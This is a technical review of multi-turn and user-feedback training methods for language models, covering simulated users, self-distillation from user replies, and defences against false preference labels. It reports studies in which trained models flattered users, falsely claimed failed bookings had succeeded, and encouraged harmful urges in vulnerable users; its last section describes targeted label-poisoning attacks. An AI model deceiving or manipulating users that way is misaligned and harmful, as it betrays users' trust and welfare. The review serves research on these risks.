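Fresh transcripts and credit for later turns each added about 2.7 points to the average, and together they added about 5. REFUEL also beat the much larger Llama-3.1-70B on the fourth and fifth turns, though not on the first three. With 500 test conversations, the figure for each turn has a standard error of about two points.

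In a simpler version of the experiment, with the user's questions fixed in advance, REFUEL again had the highest win rate, at 79.6% compared with 73.4% for the next best method. But training any turn on transcripts from the dataset had a win rate of only 34.4%, so the two benefits are not always additive.

### Comparing complete conversations

Shani and colleagues' multi-turn preference optimization (MTPO) extends the Nash objective from single answers to conversations, without a reward model. It seeks a policy whose complete conversations win at least half the time against any other policy's. A preference model learns from pairs of conversations that start from the same prompt, with the better one labelled. The policy then holds new conversations and trains on the preference model's comparisons of them.

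To train each reply, MTPO redefines the Q-value. Q(s, y) becomes the chance that a conversation continued from s with reply y beats a separate conversation that the opponent starts from the beginning, minus the KL penalties still to come. In each round, with step size η and penalty strength α, the new probability of a reply is proportional to

π_ref(y)^(αη) × π(y)^(1 − αη) × exp(η × Q(s, y))

Under this update, the policy converges to the unique Nash solution of the penalised game. If all Q-values lie between −M and M, the KL divergence between that solution and the policy after t rounds is at most 32HM² / (α²(t + 1)). With ten turns, α at 0.1 and M at 1, the bound falls below 0.1 after about 320,000 rounds, forty times as many as the single-turn Nash-MD bound needs. As with Nash-MD, the proof covers exact updates to a table of probabilities.

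MTPO also has a different goal from REFUEL because, like Nash-MD, it counts wins and not their size. In the example with scores of 8 and −1, the question wins only 45% of comparisons, so without a penalty MTPO would choose the immediate answer. REFUEL's objective is probably better for a developer who cares about rare large benefits.

For the experiments, Shani and colleagues built Education Dialogue, in which a teacher model explains a topic to a student model with its own learning style. Google's Gemini Ultra wrote the initial conversations, labelled the preferences and judged the results. With a teacher of 3 billion parameters, a variant of MTPO won 95% of the time against a model trained on preferences between single replies, and 86% of the time against one trained with a conversation-level reward model. With 770 million parameters, the figures were 72% and 71%.

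One of the baselines used labels that compared single replies after the conversation had continued to the end from each, so the labels already reflected later turns. The MTPO variant still beat it 63% of the time with a smaller model as judge, which strengthens the case for conversation-level training. Shani and colleagues suggest that such labels become biased because the policy changes during training, which changes how the conversation would continue from each reply. REFUEL avoids this by generating new continuations in every round.

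### A test with real users

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, estimate a reply's value by simulating what comes next. For each candidate reply, a language model plays the user for up to w more turns. The reply's reward is the average, over several simulated futures, of

task success + interactivity − a penalty for length

Task success might mean that the final code passes its tests, and a language model judges interactivity. Any standard training algorithm, such as PPO or DPO, can then use this reward. The evidence for the method is empirical. It needs a simulated user and a reference solution for each task, but no human labels.

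Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with GPT-4o-mini simulating the user. The table compares the original model, that model instructed to ask questions, and the version trained with online DPO.

| Task | Original | Told to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: similarity to a target article (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code that passes its tests (%) | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| Maths accuracy (%) | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 |

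Training with rewards based only on the immediate reply gave worse results on the document task, and looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between benefit and computation. On a separate test, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but also on 28% of questions that were already clear, up from 10%.

In the user study, 201 people each wrote a document with one of the three assistants over at least eight turns. Compared with the original model, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. People took longest with the model that had only been told to ask questions. Some users complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given, but the study is still some of the best evidence that training for the whole conversation helps real people.

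### The simulated user's faults

REFUEL and CollabLLM both require returning to an earlier point in a conversation and trying another reply. This is easy when a language model plays the user but impossible with a person, who remembers the first attempt. People are also expensive. Wu and colleagues paid $10 per conversation, and each took 28 minutes on average, so 1,000 comparisons between two complete conversations would cost $20,000 and take about 950 hours. In practice, multi-turn training therefore depends mainly on simulated users.

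A policy can learn to exploit a simulated user's unrealistic habits even when the training algorithm is sound. In the cover-letter example, suppose the final result is worth 0.9 if the user answers the question and 0.2 if the user gives up. Asking is then better than writing the letter immediately only if more than 43% of users answer. Training with a simulated user that always answers leads the model to ask every time, even if most real users would give up.

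Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, measured how much the choice of simulated user matters by training copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with the same judges and algorithm but different simulated users. One simulated user was a model told to play a user, which is the usual approach. Another was the same model fine-tuned on what real people wrote in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. They tested the assistants with both simulated users and with 283 people.

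| Conversation partner | Before training | Trained with role-played user | Trained with fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-played user (judges' score out of 100) | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned user (judges' score out of 100) | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| People (win rate against the untrained model, %) | – | 50.6 | 58.1 |

Training with the role-played user added 20 points in conversations with that user but brought no detectable gain in conversations with people. Giving the role-played user a personality helped on an automatic benchmark. Using a larger model to play that user made no significant difference, though a larger model for the fine-tuned user did produce a better assistant.

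The simulated user may not be the only problem. The assistant trained with the role-played user also gained 12 points with the more realistic one, yet people saw no improvement. The judges that gave those scores also supplied the training reward, so the assistant may also have learned to produce replies that those judges score highly.

These results seem to conflict with CollabLLM, which also used a role-played user and still helped people. The two projects differ in their models and rewards, but how they collected people's judgements may also matter. Wu and colleagues' participants rated a conversation with one assistant, while Suh and colleagues' participants chose between two replies at every turn and continued from their choice. People choosing this way can reject a good clarifying question, just as one scored 0.4 against 0.6 in the cover-letter example. No study has yet used both measures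 on the same assistants.

### Measuring realism

A model can sound like a person without behaving like one. *TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested both using real customer-service chats, in which the outcome was whether the user gave contact details to the business. Real users did so 51% of the time, compared with 6% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users and 80% when Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro did.

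TRACER first imitates real users' messages, then trains by reinforcement learning to match how a real user's willingness rose and fell during the chat and where it ended. Its overall rate was 50.5%. Since a simulator could match the average while getting every individual wrong, Chen and colleagues also checked each session, and TRACER matched the real outcome 79% of the time. Other measures covered groups of similar users, conversation length and how the content developed. Annotators shown a real and a simulated conversation picked out the real one 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. When the simulator was a general-purpose model, they were right more than 98% of the time.

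The version of TRACER that had only imitated messages fooled annotators fairly often, since they were right 62% of the time. But its simulated users gave contact details in just 12% of chats, so fine-tuning on human messages may not be enough when training depends on users' decisions.

All these measurements of realism used a fixed assistant that the company had deployed. A policy changes during training, and it may reach situations where nobody knows how real users would behave. Chen and colleagues leave training assistants with TRACER to future work. Using the outcome as a training signal would also need care, because a user who gives contact details hasn't necessarily received good help. Among seven assistants, those with better replies did not reliably get more contact details.

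Training the simulator can also create faults. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) warns that a simulator rewarded only for covering its task may put every detail in its first message. An assistant trained with that simulator would have no incentive to learn to ask questions. To prevent this, the paper proposes rewarding the simulator for both natural behaviour and task coverage.

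### Which reply deserves the credit?

Most current systems train on complete conversations with a version of GRPO. The simplest version gives every reply in a conversation the same credit, so one bad reply among ten good ones can make all eleven less likely. Enough samples will average this out, but the number needed grows with the length of the conversation. Suppose each user message shifts the final score at random with a standard deviation of 0.3. To estimate a 0.1 difference between two replies with a standard error of 0.05, a comparison like REFUEL's needs about 140 pairs of continuations when two user messages remain, and about 720 when ten remain. CollabLLM's short window reduces this noise but leaves out any later effects.

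Several methods from 2026 use evidence from within the conversation to assess individual replies. FACA, from *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026), combines the final task reward with credit based on the simulated user's next reaction. *EIBench* (2026) rewards changes in the simulated user's emotions and relationship with the assistant. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) has the simulator rate each turn, so no separate judge is needed. *MIMESIS* (2026) turns the simulator's private thoughts into coaching notes on each reply, which the assistant learns from in training but does not see when it is in use.

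These signals take less computation than extra continuations, but they bring back some of the original problem. A question that later saves an hour may briefly annoy the user. FACA's use of the final reward should limit this, but a method that relied on reactions alone could learn to avoid useful questions. The signals also make training depend even more on the simulator, which now supplies both the messages and the scores. Researchers also haven't settled how much weight long conversations should get, a question that *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026) addresses.

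### What people can label

*InterMT* is one such human dataset, covering conversations that mix text and images. It contains 15,604 starting questions, about 52,600 conversations and 32,459 human preference annotations. Thirty full-time annotators judged single turns on four qualities, such as fit with the context, and whole conversations on five, such as completeness and consistent style. They also wrote critiques and suggested improvements, and a second group checked their work. But language models wrote both sides of the conversations, so the annotators were judging conversations with simulated users.

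Replacing the annotators with language models doesn't work well yet. The models tested, which included GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, agreed with people about 60% of the time on single turns and markedly less often on whole conversations. Newer models may do better, but language models' judgements already provide the labels in Shani and colleagues' experiments and most of the rewards elsewhere in this literature.

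InterMT also found turn-level labels more effective than conversation-level labels for training a model to predict people's judgements, while Shani and colleagues found that conversation-level labels produced better policies. Both can be true, because choosing a reply requires knowing what the user would say after different replies, and predicting opinions about an existing transcript doesn't. Neither result accounts for annotators' time, and an annotator could label many single turns in the time it takes to read a ten-turn conversation.

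Users can also change what they want during a conversation. In an example from InterMT, a user asks for a picture of a vase, sees it, and only then wants the vase moved. A judgement at the end can reflect this new wish, but it doesn't show whether the assistant helped the user discover a better goal or talked the user into accepting a worse result. Training on final satisfaction rewards both equally. Asking people again a week later might separate some of these cases, but it would add to the cost, and someone would still have to decide whether the earlier or later preference counts.

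An annotator who has read a whole conversation could also mark the reply where the conversation went right or wrong, with little extra time. Training could use those marks to assign credit to individual replies without relying on a simulated user's mood. Language models may help with the marking, because in InterMT's tests they came close to human level at recognising the crucial steps in a conversation, though they were poor at scoring it.

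## Can users' ordinary replies serve as training feedback?

Chatbot users react to answers without being asked. In one example, a user writes "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?", the assistant answers "YES, water is wet", and the user replies "I said YES or NO only". The reply shows that the answer broke an instruction, and a careful reader can work out which words broke it.

Standard methods can't use such a reply directly. It isn't a preference label, because there is no second answer to compare. Treating it as a thumbs-down would also penalize the "YES", which was fine. It isn't a demonstration either, because the user never writes out the correct answer, and imitating the reply would only teach the model to complain.

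Users often give feedback in their replies. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. About 27% were opening requests and 40% were new requests. Another 27% refined or criticised the previous attempt, 5% repeated a request without adding to it, and 1% expressed praise.

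### Rescoring an answer in hindsight

A model can often correct its answer once it has read the user's complaint. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, turn this ability into a training signal. Their method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), needs only a conversation x, the model's answer y and the user's next message o:

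1. Compute the probability of each token of y given x, as usual.
2. Add o to the prompt, with a note that it is a future message from the user and should guide the answer. Compute the probabilities of the same tokens again.
3. Give each token a signal equal to its log-probability in step 2 minus its log-probability in step 1.
4. Make tokens with a positive signal more likely and tokens with a negative signal less likely, in proportion to the signal.

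Suppose "YES" had a probability of 0.5 at first and 0.55 after the model saw the complaint. Its signal is log(0.55/0.5), or about +0.1. If the probability of the comma after it fell from 0.6 to 0.03, the comma's signal is about −3. Training then barely changes the probability of "YES" and teaches the model to stop after it.

The corresponding loss is the sum, over all positions in the answer, of

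KL(π(next token | x, earlier tokens) ‖ π(next token | x, o, earlier tokens))

The second distribution comes from the same model with the reply in its prompt, and each update treats that distribution as fixed. Distillation usually trains one model to match a stronger one, but here the teacher and student are the same model, and the teacher's only advantage is access to the reply. If the policy generated the answers itself, step 4 follows the gradient of this loss on average.

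The method needs no rule for deciding which replies are feedback. When a user asked for an email and then for 27 × 4, the training signals on the email were close to zero. But the model can learn only from corrections it can already interpret, which may be why weaker models gained less.

### Does this maximise what the user wants?

Kleine Buening and colleagues offer an idealised argument that it does. They assume that users choose their replies according to a hidden reward r(x, y, o), so that the probability of a reply is p(o | x) × exp(r(x, y, o)) / Z(x, y). They also assume that the model with the reply in its prompt behaves as if it had applied Bayes' rule, multiplying the original probability of y by p(o | x, y) / p(o | x). Substituting the first formula into the second and averaging over replies gives

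average signal for answer y = r(x, y) − log Z(x, y)

where r(x, y) is the average reward of that answer.

This result is weaker than it appears, because Z depends on the answer. In DPO, Z depends only on the prompt, so it cancels. Here, adding 10 to an answer's reward for every possible user reply also adds 10 to log Z, so the signal doesn't change. The formula measures how far an answer shifts users' replies from their usual ones, in either direction. Suppose one answer gets thanks 90% of the time and complaints 10%, another gets the reverse, and the model gives each answer equally often. Both answers then have the same average signal, 0.37.

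The second assumption also conflicts with how the method works. Under Bayes' rule, a complaint should raise the probability of the answers that tend to provoke it, so "I said YES or NO only" should make "YES, water is wet" *more* likely. SDPO depends on the model doing the opposite, by treating the complaint as an instruction. The argument for the method therefore depends on the experimental results.

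### Learning from complaints about other models

The main training data was WildFeedback, a selection of about 20,000 WildChat conversations that contain signs of feedback. About 6,000 had no follow-up message, and the other 14,000 yielded about 50,000 interactions, each with a conversation, an answer and a reply. The table gives scores before and after training. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and the hard prompts are mostly maths and coding.

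| Model and data | AlpacaEval | IFEval | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, WildFeedback | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, WildFeedback | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO, WildFeedback | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, random WildChat | 49.3 → 50.7 | 83.9 → 84.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 | 13.7 → 14.0 |

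When the models trained on the selected data, the clearest decline was in Qwen3-4B's score on hard prompts. Qwen3-8B's score on hard prompts also fell slightly when it trained on unselected conversations. Most of the gains were modest. Qwen3-8B's gain on IFEval, for example, amounts to about six of the 541 prompts.

GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote the logged answers, so the models being trained learned from complaints about mistakes they might never have made. Using other models' answers also makes the loss a biased approximation of the on-policy version. The gains don't come from copying the older models, since ordinary SFT on the same answers cut Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score to 18.9. Another useful control would be to swap the users' replies between conversations, which would show how much of the gain depends on what each user said.

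SDPO did use fresh answers in its personalisation tests, but the users were simulated. After 200 interactions with a user who liked short, casual answers, Qwen3-4B beat its original version more than 95% of the time. When that user's tastes reversed, the model soon adapted.

### Rewriting the answer instead

Jin and colleagues have the model rewrite its answer after seeing the user's follow-up, then use DPO to train it to favour the rewrite over the original. Their second method also covers requests that got no follow-up. A language model writes a short description of a user's preferences from their past conversations. A reward model uses this description to score 64 candidate answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers become a training pair.

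The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on new requests from WildChat users. With each user's history as context, OpenAI's o3 judged the model's answers against ChatGPT's original ones.

| Training | Win rate on users' own requests (%) | AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 20.9 |
| Rewrites that ignore the reply | 46.3 | 34.7 |
| Rewrites guided by the reply | 52.0 | 35.2 |
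| Rewards that ignore the user | 47.9 | 77.0 |
| Rewards based on the user's history | 51.3 | 77.9 |

Information about users added three to six points when the judge knew the user, and less than one on AlpacaEval, which has no user history. This makes sense if much of what people reveal in their replies is personal. In a small study, ten people preferred the two user-informed models to the original Llama 73% and 74% of the time, but didn't compare those models with the versions that ignored users.

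The gains also depended heavily on a reward model that discarded bad rewrites. Without that filter, the average gain was about 3 points on both kinds of test, compared with 23 and 18 points with it. Another weakness is that the researchers kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's answers with Llama's, so a user's request for more detail could follow an answer that was already detailed.

### Useful to one person or to everyone?

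Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that learning from users' replies can make a model worse. GPT-4o-mini rewrote answers that had drawn complaints, either with or without seeing the complaint, and smaller models trained on the rewrites. With WildChat data, using rewrites made with the complaint instead of without it raised Vicuna-7B's score on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, from 6.4 to 6.9. On WildBench, which has longer and more precise requests, it lowered Vicuna's score from 28.0 to 23.4 and Mistral-7B's from 51.7 to 31.8. One possible reason is that a model trained to guess unstated wishes follows clear instructions less closely.

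In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that the evaluation misses the benefit of user feedback. In their tests on real conversations, showing the model the user's complaint raised the share of answers it fixed from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for Qwen3-8B. In some cases, only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem. A stronger Gemini model that compared the two revisions in these cases without seeing the complaint chose the fixed one only 34% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen3-8B.

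Don-Yehiya and colleagues make a good case that users' replies help to repair the answer at hand. But they measured success by whether the revision did what the complaint asked, which naturally favours a version written in response to that complaint. In real conversations, this automatic measure also agreed poorly with human checks, a serious problem for anyone who uses a language model to judge such training. Agreement was much better when the researchers had planted the errors themselves, but even then the judge chose the corrected version of Gemini's answers only 55% of the time. The researchers didn't train a model on the repairs, so they don't show that doing so would improve its answers to the next user.

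A correction that is right for one user may be wrong for others. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the model shouldn't conclude that everyone wants vegan pasta. Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimate that only 48% of the negative feedback in real conversations should apply to everyone who asks the same question.

In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) build this distinction into training. Their method, SLIFT, splits each reply into parts and sorts them into corrections that any valid answer must satisfy, optional preferences, and parts with nothing to learn from. For Qwen3-8B, these made up 19%, 43% and 38% of the parts in real feedback. One adapter learns the corrections through a version of SDPO. A second takes the request and the first adapter's answer as input, then either leaves that answer unchanged or suggests a refinement.

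Training on examples of leaving answers unchanged was important. Without them, the IFEval score of a 14-billion-parameter Ministral model fell from 69.7 to 57.6. Sending the optional preferences through the first adapter did less damage, lowering the AlpacaEval score from 66.4 to 64.6.

On a benchmark with simulated feedback, SLIFT raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 55.9, while SDPO reached 49.6. But a language model rated the simulated users' feedback as fully usable in 97% of tasks, compared with 50% for real users. Training Ministral on real feedback raised its win rate on new requests from the same source by only about one point.

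### Who replies, and who is paying attention?

Most satisfied users say nothing, and so do many who have given up. Suppose 900 of 1,000 users are satisfied. If 2% of them comment and 40% of the other 100 do, the developer sees 18 positive comments and 40 complaints, so 69% of the comments are negative even though 90% of users are satisfied.

SDPO skips conversations that end without a reply, so it learns only from users who continue. Counting silence as disapproval would also bias the feedback, because it would count users who left satisfied as dissatisfied. A developer could estimate the bias by asking a random sample of silent users what they thought, but these requests interrupt people, and some would ignore them too.

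Users who do respond may not be careful. ChatGPT sometimes shows two answers and asks which is better, and a user in a hurry may click on either. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose generating the two answers with different models, one known to be stronger. If careful judges prefer the stronger model's answer with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η, between 0 and 1, chooses it with probability

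1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

When μ is 0.9, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model about 45 times in 50, while a user with an attentiveness η of 0.2 picks it about 29 times. An algorithm estimates each user's attentiveness from these counts, and the developer drops the least attentive users. In simulations with 400 users, dropping a fifth of them raised the win rates of models trained with DPO by 1 to 6 points.

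These tests used a reward model to simulate attentive users, so all of them shared one standard. The basic version of the method also assumes that all attentive users prefer the stronger model at the same rate. An attentive user who likes the weaker model's plainer style would look inattentive, and the filter could remove the minority preferences that direct user feedback might have revealed.

### When users reward being pleased

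*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a live test at Meta of optimising for users' reactions, using the heart that people can attach to a message from Meta's chatbot. About 0.1% of messages get a heart, often in emotional conversations or at a friendly goodbye. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts, counting messages without one as negative examples, and combined it with existing rewards for helpfulness and safety. They compared three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each on at least a million prompts from real users.

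| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts (%) | Change in helpfulness score (%) | Messages containing "bye" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | +9.7 | −4 | 2.0 |
| 0.3 | +28 | −16 | 2.8 |

The helpfulness score comes from a reward model trained on expert annotators' choices. Safety scores fell as well, and the chatbot became more cheerful. With the highest weight, it sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who weren't leaving. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original, although these questions can improve the rest of a conversation. The reward model for hearts had a correlation of 0.95 between its predictions and the heart rates of earlier chatbots, so it probably wasn't just a poor predictor of hearts. No live test of similar size seems to have appeared in 2026, when researchers mostly used old conversations or simulated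 users.

OpenAI has described a similar failure in ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model told users what they wanted to hear, flattering them and endorsing their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In May, it said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Offline tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. Because several things changed at once, the incident doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

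Simulations suggest that worse behaviour is possible. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with repeated rounds of KTO on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a booking tool failed with an error the user couldn't see, and the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users asked a chatbot therapist about harmful urges. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged them, while still giving everyone else sensible advice.

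Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to have these weaknesses, so the experiments don't show how often this would happen with real people. Average scores can miss the behaviour because standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity don't include the cues that trigger it. Scores on those tests barely changed after training. Paid annotators are harder to target in this way, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer.

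SDPO can still train a model to please users, even though it has no explicit reward for approval. If a user replies "stop nagging me about smoking", the model will probably assign its earlier health warning a lower probability once it is given that reply, and training would then make the model less likely to give such warnings. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that users could steer a model towards unsafe behaviour through repeated interaction.

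### What can filtering fix?

A good filter can remove irrelevant replies, careless clicks and personal tastes that don't generalise. It can also catch some approval of harmful answers. In conversations from Chatbot Arena, Liu and colleagues found users praising a model for answering requests it should have refused, and an independent judge could often spot these cases.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini veto harmful conversations before each round of training. The veto reduced harm in some settings, but in the booking task the model stopped lying and learned to talk users out of booking. Mixing in safety data worked less well, even when it made up three quarters of the training set. It improved some benchmark scores but did not remove the harmful behaviour.

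Filters also can't recover information that the user never had. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained small Qwen3 models every night on the day's attempts that a judge had accepted. In the customer-service tests, the judge was a separate model that read only the customer's side of the conversation. It interpreted the simulated customers' reactions correctly, but the customers couldn't see whether the agent had completed their request. In 80% of the attempts the judge accepted, the agent had failed and the customer had thanked it anyway.

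Results were better in a shopping task, where the user could see what the agent had bought. An early judge counted polite thanks as approval, and three of five models collapsed. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, and ignored silence and vague replies. For two weeks, four of five models then performed close to models trained on true outcomes, but by day 60 they had fallen to the level of models that judged their own work. Their lessons were still mostly correct, but the stricter filter had left too few of them.

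Where users can't see the outcome, the developer has to check it directly, for example by looking for the booking in the database. Flattery is harder to deal with because the feedback may be accurate. A user who gives a heart to a flattering answer did like it, so filtering out careless or confused users better would only make the model better at flattery. The developer needs a separate measure of whether the answer helped, and has to decide how much weight to give approval relative to that measure. Han and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, optimising for hearts only among answers that already score well on helpfulness. That seems more sensible than adding the two scores, since a warm tone could no longer make up for bad advice.

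### Consent

WildChat's users got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their conversations. People who complain to a commercial chatbot may just want a better answer, without realising that their words could train it. Their replies can also reveal much more than a click, especially if a developer combines months of conversations into a description of the person, as Jin and colleagues do. Deleting a conversation doesn't undo its effect on a model already trained on it. Kleine Buening and colleagues call for transparency, consent and governance, but don't say what these should involve.

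Kongsilp studies training on the user's own device. This would keep conversations private, but it would also make it harder for anyone else to notice that a model had learned to flatter or manipulate its only user.

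## How much harm can false preference labels do, and what limits it?

Suppose 500 of 10,000 preference labels are false. If the errors are random, about 95% of the labels on every subject are still right, and a model trained on them learns much the same preferences as it would from correct labels. An attacker who chose which labels to change could use all 500 on one drug, leaving no honest labels about it. The false labels could also come from 5% of labellers exaggerating to pull the model towards their own tastes. Those labels may look exactly like the sincere judgements of people with stronger views.

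Each defence relies on some difference between false labels and true ones. A correction can average out random errors because they don't push the model in any one direction. An attacker's changes do, but a developer can hope that they make up a small share of the data. Strategic labellers respond to incentives, so a developer can try to remove their reason to lie. A defence can fail completely when the difference it relies on is absent.

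### Correcting for random flips

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) assumes that every label flips with the same probability e, below one half. If people prefer A with probability p, the recorded labels favour A with probability e + (1 − 2e)p. This moves every preference towards 50–50 but reverses none. With e at 0.2, for example, a 90% preference becomes 74% and a 60% preference becomes 56%.

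Their method, robust DPO (rDPO), undoes this shrinkage. Let L be the DPO loss for a pair as recorded and L′ the loss with its labels swapped. The corrected loss is

[(1 − e) × L − e × L′] / (1 − 2e)

In the earlier example with a margin of 0.3, L is 0.554 and L′ is 0.854. If e is 0.2 and the label is correct, the corrected loss is (0.443 − 0.171) / 0.6, or about 0.454. If the label is flipped, the two losses trade places and the corrected loss is 0.954. The label is correct 80% of the time and flipped 20% of the time, so the average is 0.554, exactly the loss the true label would have given.

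This works for any e and any margin. A correct label contributes −e(1 − e)L′ to the average and a flipped one contributes +e(1 − e)L′, so these terms cancel. The terms in L add up to ((1 − e)² − e²)L = (1 − 2e)L, and dividing by 1 − 2e leaves L. The corrected loss is therefore unbiased, meaning that its average over the flips equals the loss on clean labels.

The correction increases the error bound by a factor of 1 / (1 − 2e), where e is the fraction of labels flipped, so reaching the same accuracy takes 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many labels. That is about 2.8 times as many with 20% of labels flipped and 25 times as many with 40%.

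Chowdhury and colleagues tested rDPO by training GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews after flipping 40% of the preference labels. The average reward was 0.99 with rDPO and 0.88 with ordinary DPO. Ordinary DPO on clean labels also reached 0.99. The conditions were close to ideal for rDPO, because the flips were random and the researchers had kept only pairs with a clear difference in quality. A developer with real labels doesn't know the flip rate e, so the researchers suggest tuning e by cross-validation.

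The corrected loss also keeps falling without limit as the margin grows, because it equals the ordinary loss minus e / (1 − 2e) times the margin. Opposing labels on similar pairs normally stop the margins from growing indefinitely, but a large network that memorises each pair separately could keep widening them. The proof avoids this problem by limiting the size of the model's parameters.

A simpler approach is to include label flips in the model of the labeller. If the policy implies that the recorded winner is truly preferred with probability P, training maximises the probability of the recorded label, e + (1 − 2e)P, where e is the probability of a flip. Chowdhury and colleagues rejected this loss because it is biased, but *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (Weng, He and Zhou, 2026) proves that a policy trained with it still learns at a near-optimal rate. In the paper's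 test with GPT-2-large and about 38% of labels flipped, this loss, an unbiased one and a squared one all led to win rates of 64% to 66% against the SFT model.

People's honest mistakes may not be random either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that inconsistent answers in two RLHF datasets leaned in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Random label flips at a fixed rate below 50% would not reverse a large majority. The removed annotators might have held different views as well as made more mistakes, so the filtered verdicts aren't necessarily right.

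### Why targeted flips defeat the correction

Suppose an attacker flips every label on one subject, and these make up 5% of all labels. With e set to the overall flip rate of 0.05, rDPO treats each of these false labels as 95% likely to be correct. It even learns from them slightly faster than ordinary DPO does, because the correction increases every label's effect on training, by about 11% at the start. A perfect estimate of the overall flip rate would not help, because the correction requires the rate to be the same everywhere.

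Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, assume a much stronger opponent. The attacker inspects the whole dataset and then changes up to a share α of its records, including the answers as well as the labels. Their general method has four steps:

1. Filter and rescale the records, so that altered answers with extreme features can't dominate the fit.
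2. Fit the reward model to the share 1 − α of records that it explains best. The algorithm fits the model, sets aside the records it finds least likely, refits, and repeats until the fit stops improving.
3. Collect all the reward functions that explain the data almost as well as this one.
4. Choose a policy that does well even under the least favourable of these reward functions, using a reinforcement learning method that also tolerates corrupted data.

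With good enough coverage, a simpler version skips step 3 and trains directly on the reward from step 2.

The trimming in step 2 can also remove honest minority labels, because it doesn't distinguish them from false ones. Suppose honest labels favour A over B by 80 to 20, and an attacker changes ten of them to make it 70 to 30. Dropping the ten least likely labels removes ten for B, leaving 70 to 20, or 78% for A, which is close to the true 80%. But if nobody attacks, the same trimming turns 80 to 20 into 80 to 10, or 89% for A.

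More data doesn't remove this difficulty. If 55% of honest labels favour A and an attacker changes 10% of all labels from A to B, 45% favour A. Untouched labels from people who prefer B could show the same split. Even a billion labels wouldn't let the developer distinguish the two cases, so some error remains.

How large that error can be depends on what the comparisons cover. If they give enough information about every feature, Mandal and colleagues' bound on the lost reward grows almost in proportion to α, the fraction of records corrupted. Under two weaker conditions, which mainly require coverage of the answers a good policy would give, the bound grows like √α or the fourth root of α. With 1% of records corrupted, these three factors are about 0.01, 0.1 and 0.32, before multiplying by constants that depend on the problem.

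Coverage matters this much because an attacker can concentrate on whatever the data covers least. If only 1% of comparisons involve warnings about drug interactions, an attacker who controls 1% of the records can control everything the model learns about those warnings. The strongest version of the theorem excludes this case by requiring a measure of coverage to be at least five times α, even for the least-covered feature.

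### When labels are both private and corrupted

Preference labels can reveal private opinions, so some systems randomly flip some of them. In randomised response, a user's device flips each label with a known probability e before sending it. The developer can't be sure what any one person chose but can still estimate what people choose on average.

Weng and colleagues combine this noise with false labels. In their setting, each label has the same chance α of being replaced by a bad one, and the answers are untouched. Leaving out constants and minor factors, they bound the lost reward by

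corruption before the privacy noise: K × (c × √(log M / n) + α)

corruption after the privacy noise: K × (c × √(log M / n) + c × α)

M is the number of candidate policies, n is the number of comparisons and c is 1 / (1 − 2e), the same factor as in rDPO. K measures how difficult coverage is.

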